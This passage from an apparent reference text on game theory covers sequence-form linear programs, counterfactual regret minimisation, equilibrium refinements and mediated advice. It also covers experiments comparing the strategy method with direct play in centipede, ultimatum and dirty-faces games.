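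This ranking is the same for tables and trees, as long as the modeller measures computation relative to the size of the form in use. But converting a tree to a table can make it much larger. Suppose each of two players gets one of 13 cards, looks at it, and chooses between two actions without seeing the other's choice. Each player has 13 information sets and therefore $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ plans, so the table has about 67 million cells. Merging duplicate plans doesn't shrink the table, because no plan makes any of the player's decisions unreachable.

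In very small games, the table can be more compact than the tree. In *Revisiting Game Representations*, Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021) point out that rock, paper, scissors needs only a table with three rows and three columns, while its tree has 13 nodes and two information sets. The tree is more compact for their other example, Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. Each player has six decisions with two actions each, and therefore 64 plans. Describing a player's strategy takes 63 probabilities in the table and six in the tree.

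### The sequence form

The sequence form puts payoffs in a matrix, as a table does, but is close to the tree in size. A sequence is the list of actions one player takes on the way to some point in the game. In the example with 13 cards, each player has 27 sequences, made up of 26 with one action and the empty sequence for having done nothing yet. In general, a player has one more sequence than the total number of actions at all of that player's information sets.

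The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo arrived at the same constraints in 1992, and von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) developed them into a full alternative to the payoff table. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel worked together on algorithms that use this alternative.

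A player using the sequence form gives each sequence a weight, which is the probability of choosing all the actions in it if the other players and chance make them possible. A complete set of weights is called a realisation plan. Let $\sigma_h$ be the sequence that leads to information set $h$. The weights $x$ must satisfy

$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a} x(\sigma_h a) = x(\sigma_h) \text{ for every } h, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

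The weight of the sequence leading to an information set is divided among the actions there. With perfect recall, only one sequence leads to each information set, so this constraint is well defined.

For example, player 1 in the four-dollar game can take or leave the money at his first decision and, if he leaves it, again at his second. His weights have to satisfy

$$x_{\text{take}} + x_{\text{leave}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{leave, take}} + x_{\text{leave, leave}} = x_{\text{leave}}.$$

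The mixed strategy we converted earlier gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first pair and 1/6 and 1/3 for the second. We recover the behaviour strategy by dividing each weight by the weight of the sequence that leads to the decision.

The weights make payoffs linear in each player's variables. In a behaviour strategy, the probability of reaching an end includes the product of the player's own move probabilities, and a linear program can't contain products of variables. A sequence's weight represents that product as a single variable. For each pair of sequences, the modeller finds the ends where both players have played exactly those sequences, multiplies player 1's payoff at each end by the probability of the chance moves on the way, and adds up the results. These sums form a matrix $A$, and player 1's average payoff is $x^\top A y$, where $y$ contains player 2's weights.

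### Deriving the linear program

Write player 1's constraints as $Ex = e$ and player 2's as $Fy = f$. In a zero-sum game, if $x$ is fixed, player 2 solves

$$\min_y \; x^\top A y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fy = f, \; y \ge 0.$$

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* start from this fact. Here the dual is

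$$\max_q \; f^\top q \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^\top q \le A^\top x.$$

Since player 1 also wants this value to be as large as possible, he can choose $x$ and $q$ together:

$$\max_{x,\,q} \; f^\top q \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^\top q \le A^\top x, \quad Ex = e, \quad x \ge 0.$$

This is a single linear program whose size grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The vector $q$ has one entry for the start of the game and one for each of player 2's information sets. Each entry is the payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 from that point on, weighted by the probability of reaching it. Solving the program therefore performs backward induction for player 2 while finding player 1's best plan.

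Myerson's card game is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 draws a red or black card and then raises or folds. After a raise, player 2 meets or passes. Each colour has probability 1/2, so the entries of $A$ are half the payoffs in the tree. Blank cells are zero.

| Player 1's sequence | Player 2: empty | Player 2: meet | Player 2: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise on red | | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fold on red | 1/2 | | |
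| Raise on black | | −1 | 1/2 |
| Fold on black | −1/2 | | |

Let $r$ and $b$ be the weights for raising on red and black, so the weights for folding are $1-r$ and $1-b$. Player 2 has one information set, so $q$ has two entries, $q_0$ for the start and $q_1$ for the decision after a raise. The program is to maximise $q_0$ subject to

$$q_0 - q_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b), \qquad q_1 \le r - b, \qquad q_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(r+b),$$

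with $r$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. There is one constraint for each column of the matrix. Combining the first constraint with each of the others gives

$$q_0 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(r-b) \quad \text{and} \quad q_0 \le b.$$

Increasing $r$ to 1 loosens the first limit and doesn't affect the second, so player 1 always raises on red. The limits are then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)$ and $b$, and the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $b = 1/3$. Player 1 therefore bluffs on a third of the black cards and wins 1/3 on average, as we found from the payoff table.

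The sequence form is no smaller here, since player 1 has five sequences and only four plans. But each additional kind of card adds two sequences and doubles the number of plans.

The same matrices work for games that aren't zero-sum, but a linear program can no longer solve those games. For two players, the modeller can use pivoting methods, which move from one candidate solution to the next. In *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared the sequence form with the reduced table and found that only the sequence form was practical for larger games. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, gives a method for any number of players. It starts from an easier game in which every sequence has positive weight and follows a smooth path of solutions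 to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker programs have used the sequence-form linear program on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions. For larger games, researchers usually use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. CFR works directly on the tree and improves an approximate solution over many rounds of self-play.

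1. Start with every action equally likely at every information set.
2. Work out each action's counterfactual value. This is the player's payoff from taking the action, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players would let play reach the information set. The player's own earlier choices don't count in this weight.
3. Subtract the value of the player's current mix of actions. The difference is the regret for not having played that action. Add it to a running total for the action.
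4. In the next round, play each action in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, make all actions equally likely.
5. After the last round, average the player's sequence weights over all the rounds and convert them back into probabilities of actions.

In the card game, both players begin by tossing a fair coin at every decision. Suppose player 1 has a black card. If he raises, he loses 2 or wins 1 with equal probability, for an average of −0.5. The card is black half the time, so the counterfactual value of raising is −0.25. Folding always loses 1, so its value is −0.5. His mix is worth −0.375, which gives these regrets:

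| Black card | Raise | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in round 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Probability in round 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret in round 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total after round 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Player 2 also changes strategy after the first round. Meeting a raise was worth 0 to her on average and passing was worth −0.5, so she always meets in round 2. Raising on black is then worth −1 to player 1, so he regrets not folding and bluffs only a quarter of the time in round 3.

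In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, though the strategies themselves may keep changing from round to round. A player's regret for a whole strategy is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Under the update rule, each of these grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If both players' average regrets are at most $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies. Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret doesn't guarantee that the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

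### Faster versions

The best-known improvement is CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014. It resets negative totals to zero after each round, so an action that did badly early can be chosen again sooner. In the example, the total for folding would be 0 after round 1 instead of −0.125, and 0.5 after round 2. Player 1 would then bluff one time in five instead of one in four. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average. Researchers used it in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em.

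According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error of ordinary CFR after $T$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, while that of CFR+ shrinks like $1/T$ in practice. At these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with ordinary CFR and ten times as many with CFR+. The proven worst-case rate for CFR+ is still $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Later versions change how the totals carry over. Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets before adding new ones. After round $t$, it multiplies positive totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and negative ones by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$, so with $\beta = 0$ it halves the negative totals every round. Predictive CFR+ predicts the next round's values, usually by assuming they will match the last round's, and adjusts the strategy in advance. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (May 2026) describes predictive CFR+ as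 the version that tends to perform best in most applications.

The predictive update can be unstable, however, and some of the stabilised versions need tuning. In October 2026, *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* presented a variant of the underlying update rule with constant regret, meaning that total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are played. Average regret over $T$ rounds therefore shrinks like $1/T$. Alternatives to CFR include methods that update the whole realisation plan at once. Researchers have proved the $1/T$ rate for some of these methods. For others, they have proved that the latest strategy itself approaches equilibrium, which removes the need for averaging.

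Other recent gains come from better use of hardware. In a test on the last betting round of a poker hand, *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports about one-seventh the exploitability of the open-source program PokerRL after the same running time. Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could win against a strategy. *GPU-CFR* (September 2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling the game into a fixed series of operations for a graphics processor. Modellers can combine such gains with sampling part of the tree or skipping unpromising branches, since those methods still have to go through the rest of the tree.

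It can also help to shrink the tree first. Deleting a dominated strategy shrinks a payoff table but may remove nothing from a tree, because other strategies use the same actions. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) therefore gives an algorithm for finding actions that are worse than some mix of the other actions at the same information set. It runs in polynomial time in two-player games with perfect recall, as long as the player has no later decisions. The algorithm greatly reduced the number of decisions in a two-player poker game where the only choices are to go all in or fold.

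### The memory a tree takes up

Kovařík and colleagues argue that much of CFR's reputation for speed comes from poker, where programmers don't usually use the ordinary game tree. In poker, players get their hidden cards at the start and everyone sees all the bets, so a program can use one matrix calculation to handle every combination of hidden cards that fits the same public history. An ordinary tree has a separate node for each combination.

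The test used the last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand, which has about 61 million nodes but only 21,620 decision points. All the programs in the table ran the same algorithm on a single processor thread and would produce the same strategy.

| Version of CFR | Time for 1,000 rounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tree kept in memory | 5.5 hours | 22 GB |
| Tree rebuilt as needed | 25.8 hours | 292 MB |
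| Grouped by public history | 2.9 minutes | 736 MB |
| Grouped, with a shortcut for comparing poker hands | 1.4 minutes | 526 MB |

Differences in programming quality might explain some of the gap, so Kovařík and colleagues also counted how many times each version updated a value. The tree version needed about 100 times as many updates to reach the same exploitability, which accounts for most of the gap.

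Grouping helps only if the players share a lot of public information. In blind chess, where neither player sees the other's moves, grouping would save little computation. Even working out which positions are possible is difficult. A modeller with such a game shouldn't expect the running times that researchers report for poker.

### Computing refinements without building the table

A solution of the sequence-form linear program is a Nash equilibrium, but it can leave a player's choices undefined at some information sets. If the player's own plan rules out an information set, all the weights there are zero, and dividing one by another to find the player's choice gives 0/0. The program also doesn't ensure sensible choices at information sets that the other player's strategy rules out.

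Proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often, deals with both problems. But its definition requires ranking complete plans, and a player with 13 possible cards and two actions for each would have to rank 8,192 plans.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*. Suppose a player faces 13 separate choices, each with a right and a wrong answer. The researchers rank the 13 possible mistakes from least to most harmful and give them probabilities $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$, and so on, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. They prove that some distribution over all 8,192 plans matches these probabilities and makes every worse plan much less likely than every better one. A computer needs only the 13 probabilities and never has to write out the distribution.

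They extended this result to trees, proving that finding a proper equilibrium of the tree's table has the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium. The question had been open for almost two decades. The proof depends on the structure of the tree. In a broader class of games, whose strategies can be any points that satisfy a list of linear constraints, they proved that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard.

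Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently reached a related result. They rank sequences by the most that a player can still get after committing to each one, and prove that this gives the same equilibria as ranking whole plans. They also developed methods to compute these equilibria for any number of players. In a separate paper, Hou and colleagues use the sequence form to select perfect equilibria of the table. Their method starts with players who choose almost regardless of payoffs and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs.

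A modeller still has to choose between ranking plans and ranking single actions, because the two can give different answers. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrates this with one player's decision:

```
Player 1
├── Out ──> 1
└── In ───> Player 1
            ├── Good ──> 1
            └── Bad ───> 0
```

If the player ranks whole plans, "In, then Good" is as good as Out, and a proper equilibrium may include either. If he ranks single actions and allows for his own later mistakes, In is slightly worse than Out because he might pick Bad by accident, so he must choose Out.

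The same example shows how to fill the gaps in a plan. Suppose the player makes each mistake with a small probability. As that probability shrinks, the weights of "In" and "In, then Good" both approach zero, but the ratio of the second to the first approaches 1, so he would pick Good if he reached that choice. Ganzfried's method tracks these ratios and computes this kind of equilibrium exactly in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum trees with perfect recall. Since 2006, researchers have found polynomial-time methods for most of the other well-known refinements in such games, including sequential equilibrium.

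### Advice given all at once or move by move

Changing the form affects how much computation it takes to solve a game, and when a mediator advises the players, it can also change which outcomes are possible. In a correlated equilibrium of a payoff table, the mediator gives each player a complete plan before play begins. Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, defined a version for trees in which players receive advice for an information set only when they reach it.

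Suppose Ann can stay out, which gives her 1.5 and Bob 0, or go in and play the battle of the sexes with him. If both then choose her favourite, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose his, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If their choices don't match, both get 0.

If the mediator gives all the advice at once, Ann will reject any plan to go in and choose Bob's favourite, because that plan gives her at most 1. She therefore goes in only to play her own favourite, and Bob can never average more than 1.

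Now suppose the mediator first advises Ann to go in, and tosses a coin to choose between Ann's favourite and Bob's only after she is in. She expects $\tfrac{1}{2}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 2$, which is more than 1.5, so she goes in. Once she is in, following the advice is best for both players, and Bob also averages 2. The mediator could also pick Bob's favourite three times in four, in which case Ann would average exactly 1.5 and Bob would average 2.5.

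The payoff table can't represent this second arrangement unless the modeller adds the mediator's messages to the tree before converting it. In the original table, going in and choosing Bob's favourite is strictly worse for Ann than staying out, so a modeller would delete that strategy.

Giving the advice move by move can also make computation easier. Von Stengel and Forges showed that for two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, a polynomial number of constraints describes all equilibria with move-by-move advice. Unless P equals NP, no description this short exists for advice given all at once, or for games with chance moves.

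Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only the outcome of each round. By combining advice with small payments, the mediator can learn enough about the payoffs to guide low-regret players toward the equilibrium it prefers. The average payment shrinks to zero over time.

### Commitment in a tree

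In a two-player payoff table, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can find the best one by solving one linear program for each of the follower's strategies. Each program finds the leader's best mix among those that make that follower strategy a best reply, and the leader picks the mix with the highest expected payoff.

In the entry game, as we saw earlier, staying out is a best reply if the incumbent fights with probability at least 2/3. The program for Out therefore gives the incumbent a payoff of 4, while the program for In gives it 2, so the incumbent should commit to fighting with at least that probability. If it can commit only after the entrant has moved, it gets 2, so the modeller has to specify when the commitment is made as well as what it covers.

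The follower can have exponentially many plans in larger trees, and this method needs a linear program for each plan. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2010 that finding the best commitment takes polynomial time for some kinds of tree and is NP-hard for others.

### Teams and players who forget

The sequence form and CFR's guarantee both depend on perfect recall. If a player has forgotten whether he went left or right, two different sequences lead to the same information set, and the constraint on the weights at that set is no longer well defined.

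Teams cause the same problem. Bridge partners have the same goal but can't see each other's cards, so a model that treats them as one player has to make that player forget one hand when playing the other. Like the forgetful player who tossed a coin before play, partners who agree on a joint random plan in advance may do better than partners who randomise separately.

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert a zero-sum game between two teams into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which they call the belief game. A coordinator for each team tracks every position the team might be in, given what all its members know, and prescribes an action for each thing a member might have seen privately. Any method for ordinary zero-sum games can then solve the belief game.

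The belief game can be enormous. Its size is at most about $b^{dk}$, where $b$ is the largest number of actions at a decision, $d$ is the number of moves from start to finish, and $k$ measures how much the team members' private information differs. Different lines of play often lead to the same set of possible positions, so Carminati and colleagues merge the duplicates, which turns the tree into a network. For a game with $N$ nodes, this reduces the bound to about $N(b+1)^{k+1}$. With two actions per decision, ten moves and $k = 3$, the first bound is about a billion and the second is $2{,}047 \times 3^4$, or about 166,000.

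In their experiments, computing equilibria was much faster than with existing methods when $k$ was low. No representation is likely to make every team game easy to solve, because finding the best joint random plan is NP-hard.

### Matching the method to the game

| Game | Representation | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous choice, two players, zero-sum | Payoff table | Linear program | Polynomial in the table |
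| One simultaneous choice, other payoffs | Payoff table or tensor | Pivoting or path-following | No polynomial method known |
| Perfect information | Game tree | Backward induction | Proportional to the tree |
| Simultaneous rounds with visible results, zero-sum | One table per round and history | Linear programs, solved from the end | Polynomial in the total size of the tables |
| Hidden information, two players, zero-sum, perfect recall | Sequence form | Linear program | Polynomial in the tree |
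| The same, but too large for a linear program | Tree, grouped by public history where possible | CFR+ or predictive CFR+ | One sweep per round, with an approximate answer |
| Hidden information, other payoffs, perfect recall | Sequence form | Pivoting or path-following | No polynomial method known |
| Advice given move by move, two players, no chance moves | Tree, with weights on pairs of sequences | Linear program | Polynomial in the tree |
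| Two teams, or players who forget, zero-sum | Network of the team's possible positions | CFR or a linear program | Exponential in how much private information differs |

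## Testing whether people play the tree and the table alike

A game tree and its payoff table have the same Nash equilibria, so a theory that relies only on Nash equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in both. Experimenters have tested this in two ways. Some show one group the tree and another group the table. Others describe the game to everybody in the same way, but ask some people to choose a plan in advance and others to make each move when their turn comes.

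### The strategy method

With the strategy method, people state in advance what they would do at every decision they might face, and the experimenter then plays out their plans. This turns a sequential game into a simultaneous one, as the sealed envelopes do in von Neumann's reduction. In direct play, people instead respond to moves that others have actually made.

Experimenters use the strategy method mainly because it gives them more data. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give an example from an experiment with 66 pairs. The first mover could end the game with 550 points for each player or let the second mover choose between two other divisions. Only five first movers handed over the choice, so direct play would have produced five replies from second movers instead of the 66 that the strategy method produced.

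When Selten proposed the method in 1967, his subjects played the game directly until they knew it well, then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most experimenters now skip the practice, discussion and revision, and just ask for a strategy.

### Showing people a tree or a table

In an early test published in 1994, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson showed people three games as either a tree or a table. The simplest had two stages and, like the entry game, gave one player a safe option and let the other make an empty threat. Brandts and Charness report that people were much more likely to use the threat, or to act as if they feared it, when they saw the table. The other two games had three stages and involved mixed strategies or forward induction. The effect shrank or disappeared in those games, so a tree may help people only when it makes the right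 answer easy to see.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, used small games of perfect information in which each player has two actions. First movers who saw the tree were somewhat more likely than those who saw the table to pick the action that gave the other player a meaningful choice. Second movers behaved the same way in both forms. They found that differences in ability to reason backward could not explain the first movers' shift. Cooper thinks that some people like others to have a say, and that a tree makes them more aware of this.

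Both findings would predict more entry when people see the entry game as a tree. An entrant might come in because the incumbent's threat looks empty, or because entering lets the incumbent choose. An experimenter needs a different game to separate the two explanations, one in which backward induction implies that the first mover should not let the second mover choose.

### Comparing plans with direct play

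Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method and direct play. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Differences were more common when people had few decisions to plan. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons with at most two options.

The survey's most consistent pattern is that people punished or rejected unfair behaviour more in direct play. This held in all five studies that measured it. If the methods were equivalent, the chance of all five showing this pattern would be 1 in 32. The table gives figures from Brandts and Charness's 2003 experiment with misleading messages, Brosig and colleagues' 2003 experiment on selfish choices, and Oxoby and McLeish's 2004 ultimatum game.

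| Behaviour | Direct play | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a harmful choice after a misleading message | 56% | 28% |
| Punishing a harmful choice after an accurate message | 27% | 12% |
| Punishing a selfish choice when punishment is cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 | 100% | 61% |

*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which more than 8,000 online participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. Using the strategy method instead of the direct-response method made no apparent difference to how often people rejected unfair offers or rewarded cooperation. It did make them less likely to reject fair offers or reward defection, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes. Someone who has just received a low offer may be angrier than someone who is only imagining it, but the games had neutral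 wording, so anger may have mattered less than in some earlier experiments.

Plans can also differ from direct play because people care about what they have agreed to. Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game will get an offer of either 25 or 10, and she values not having agreed to the low one at 5. In direct play, she accepts an offer of 10 because 10 is more than 5. With the strategy method, she gets the 5 for certain by planning to reject the low offer, and she loses the 10 only if that offer arrives. She therefore plans to reject it if she thinks its probability is below one half. The experimenter's payoff table is then wrong because it lists only the money.

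Experimenters often care more about how a behaviour responds to some change, such as a lower offer, than about its level. Brandts and Charness knew of no case where such an effect appeared with the strategy method but not in direct play, so they suggested that the strategy method might give a lower bound on these effects. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* gives reason to doubt this, since the effects it reports in ultimatum games differ between the methods and can change sign.

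### Six centipede games

Centipede games make a useful test because theory predicts that player 1 will stop at once, whether players move in turn or choose their plans simultaneously. People often pass instead either way. In a 12-stage version that Nagel and Tang ran in 1998, where players chose plans simultaneously, only 0.5% of games ended as theory predicts.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had 192 participants in California play six centipede games, each with six stages, in three ways:

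- **Direct play.** Players choose to stop or pass when their turn comes.
- **Reduced strategies.** Each player picks one of four plans: to stop at the first, second or third of his or her own decisions, or never to stop.
- **Full strategies.** Each player chooses to stop or pass at all three decisions, including any that the plan itself rules out.

Everyone saw the same drawing of the tree in all three versions, so the results don't depend on whether people can read a table. Half the sessions began with reduced strategies and half with full ones. Direct play always came last because it reveals what the other player did. Extra practice could therefore have affected direct play, but not the comparison between the two kinds of plan.

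To compare the methods, Hu and colleagues matched people's plans with those of the partners they had met in direct play. This gave 576 results for each method. They recorded the stage at which each game ended, or 7 if nobody stopped. The average was 3.859 in direct play, 4.002 with reduced strategies and 3.861 with full strategies. Games with reduced strategies ended significantly later than games in direct play (p = 0.044) or with full strategies (p = 0.025).

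The effect is small, since a difference of 0.14 stages is about 7% of the standard deviation. Changing how people see the payoffs can matter more. *Representation effects in the centipede game* (Crosetto and Mantovani, 2018) tested this with 210 people and a 12-stage game. Games ended at stage 3.52 on average when people were shown the payoffs at every ending, and at stage 4.18 when they had to work out the payoffs from a simple rule.

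Hu and colleagues' results also vary between games. In two of the games, each pass adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, and in two others it doubles them. In the last two, the total stays the same, but each pass makes the split more unequal.

| Game | Direct play | Reduced strategies | Full strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed growth, 0.5 per pass | 4.60 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
| Fixed growth, 0.8 per pass | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.49 |
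| Doubling, larger payoff 2.5 times the smaller | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.34 |
| Doubling, larger payoff 4 times the smaller | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Constant total, smaller payoff falls 60% per pass | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| Constant total, smaller payoff falls 20% per pass | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

The game in the top row is the six-stage centipede from earlier in this reference, with all payoffs halved. In direct play, 9% of pairs ended it at the first stage, compared with 79% for the game with a constant total and a 60% fall.

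Reduced strategies led to significantly later endings than direct play only in the two games with a constant total, and significantly later endings than full strategies only in the game in the top row. They led to earlier endings in three of the 12 comparisons involving them, but never significantly. Full strategies and direct play differed significantly only in the game with a constant total and a 60% fall.

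### Why the number of options could matter

*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) proposes the theory that this experiment was designed to test. In the model, a level-0 player chooses each available move with equal probability. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Players know the relative numbers of people at the levels below their own, but wrongly believe that nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do. They also revise their beliefs about each other's levels during the game. For example, when someone passes twice, the others think that person is less likely to be choosing at random.

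The method matters because it changes what "at random" means. In direct play, a level-0 player tosses a coin at each decision. Four of the eight full strategies stop at the first decision, so choosing evenly among them has the same result. Choosing evenly among reduced strategies does not:

| Level-0 player's behaviour | Direct play or full strategies | Reduced strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at first decision | 1/2 | 1/4 |
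| Stops at second decision | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stops at third decision | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Never stops | 1/8 | 1/4 |

More sophisticated players respond to this difference, for example in the game in the bottom row of the previous table. In that game, the players divide a total of 2, and the smaller payoff falls by 20% at each pass.

1. A level-1 player 2 gets 1.20 by stopping at stage 2. If she waits until stage 4, she gets 0.64 if player 1 stops at stage 3 and 1.49 if he passes.
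2. In direct play, she thinks he will stop at stage 3 with probability 1/2. Waiting is worth 1.06, so she stops at stage 2.
3. With reduced strategies, a player 1 who passes at stage 1 has three equally likely plans left, and only one of them stops at stage 3. Waiting is worth 1.21, so she plans to stop at stage 4.
4. A level-2 player 1 can get 1 by stopping at once. Suppose there are five level-1 players for every four at level 0, as Hu and colleagues estimated from a pilot experiment. In direct play, he expects player 2 to stop at stage 2 with probability 7/9. Passing is worth only 0.92, so he stops.
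5. With reduced strategies, he expects her to stop at stage 2 with probability 1/9. Passing and then stopping at stage 3 is worth 1.30, so he passes.

Lin and Palfrey proved that, in their model, centipede games with steadily growing payoffs end earlier in direct play than with reduced strategies, whatever the mix of levels, if the payoffs grow fast enough. They also reanalyzed a 2020 experiment by García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, in which different people used each method. The model predicts an effect in three of the experiment's four games, and only those three ended earlier in direct play.

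Battigalli proves, level by level, that the model gives the same predictions for all trees with the same full table. Random players who choose evenly among full strategies behave the same as those who choose evenly at each decision, so level-1 players face the same opponents in the table and the tree. Because random players can reach any part of the tree, a plan that is best at the start is also best at every decision a player can reach while following it. Level-2 players therefore face the same opponents too, and so on for higher levels.

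The reduced table changes the predictions only because it changes how level-0 players randomise. The difference would disappear if they chose each reduced strategy in proportion to the number of full strategies it combines. It also disappears in games where every reduced strategy combines the same number of full ones. A responder in an ordinary ultimatum game moves only once, so her full and reduced strategies are identical. This theory therefore can't explain why Oxoby and McLeish found fewer rejections with the strategy method.

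Hu and colleagues used the pilot estimate to choose two games of each type, one where the model predicted a large effect and one where it predicted a small effect. The games with large predicted effects are in the second, fourth and sixth rows of their results above. Reduced strategies had a significant effect in only one of these games, the one in the sixth row, but in two of the three games with small predicted effects. The theory predicted the direction of the overall effect better than the size of the effect in each game.

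### The dirty-faces game

In *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Lin (2025) found much larger differences in a game based on a logic puzzle. Two players each have a clean or a dirty face. They can see each other's face but not their own, and both know that at least one is dirty. In each of up to five periods, they choose at the same time whether to wait or to claim that their own face is dirty. The game ends once either player makes a claim. A correct claim earns points, but fewer in later periods, and a wrong claim loses more than a correct one earns.

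A player who sees a clean face should claim immediately, while one who sees a dirty face should wait one period. If the other player waits too, he must also have seen a dirty face, so she should claim in period 2.

Sixty people played period by period, and another 58 chose a plan in advance: to claim in one of the five periods or always to wait. A level-0 player who has waited once claims in period 2 with probability 1/2 in the first version and 1/5 in the second. Among people who saw a dirty face, the results were:

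| Behaviour after seeing a dirty face | Period by period | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in period 2, if still playing | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| Always waits | 13.9% | 36.7% |

Lin tested six combinations of payoffs and predicted how much the rate of claiming in period 2 would differ between the versions. In all six, people playing period by period claimed more often, by 30 to 43 percentage points. One prediction, of 31 points, was almost exactly right. The other five were much too low, including one that predicted a 19-point difference in the opposite direction.

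The number of options is probably not the whole explanation. People playing period by period saw the other player wait, while those choosing a plan had to imagine it and work out what it would mean. A third group choosing among all 32 full strategies would help separate these explanations. Even so, Lin's model fitted the data from both versions better than models based on noisy choices or on a failure to learn from other players' actions.

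### Noisy choice

A rival explanation is that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. In a standard version of this idea, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda u_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u_{a'}}},$$

where $u_a$ is the action's expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. If $\lambda$ is zero, they choose evenly among the options, like level-0 players.

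This can make plans differ from direct play even when the number of options stays the same. In the six-stage centipede used earlier, player 2 gets 7 by stopping at stage 6 and 6 by passing. With $\lambda = 2$, she would pass by mistake about 12% of the time in direct play. But if she plans ahead and thinks play has a 10% chance of reaching stage 6, the mistake lowers her expected payoff by only 0.1. If she chose between two plans that differ only at stage 6, then 45% of the time she would pick the plan that passes.

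Hu and colleagues fitted three models to all their data. The cognitive hierarchy had a log-likelihood of −4,270, noisy choice in equilibrium fitted much better at −3,986, and a combination of the two fitted best at −3,927 (closer to zero is better). Adding noise to the hierarchy also raised the estimated average level from 1.25 to about 4, so the hierarchy on its own may have counted many mistakes as shallow thinking.

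When they fitted the combined model to the pilot data, it correctly predicted that the effect of reduced strategies would be strongest in the games in the first and sixth rows. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they tried the combined model only after the simpler one had failed to predict where the effects would be large.

### Choosing a method for an experiment

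Each method leaves something out:

| Method | What the experimenter doesn't observe |
|---|---|
| Direct play | Choices at decisions that play never reaches |
| Reduced strategies | Choices that a player's own plan rules out, and reactions to moves the player has actually seen |
| Full strategies | Reactions to moves the player has actually seen |

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, direct play revealed a complete reduced strategy in only 730 of 1,152 cases. If player 1 stops immediately, for example, nobody learns what player 2 would have done. Still, direct play is better for finding out how people behave when they move in turn, particularly if anger or learning from earlier moves could affect their choices.

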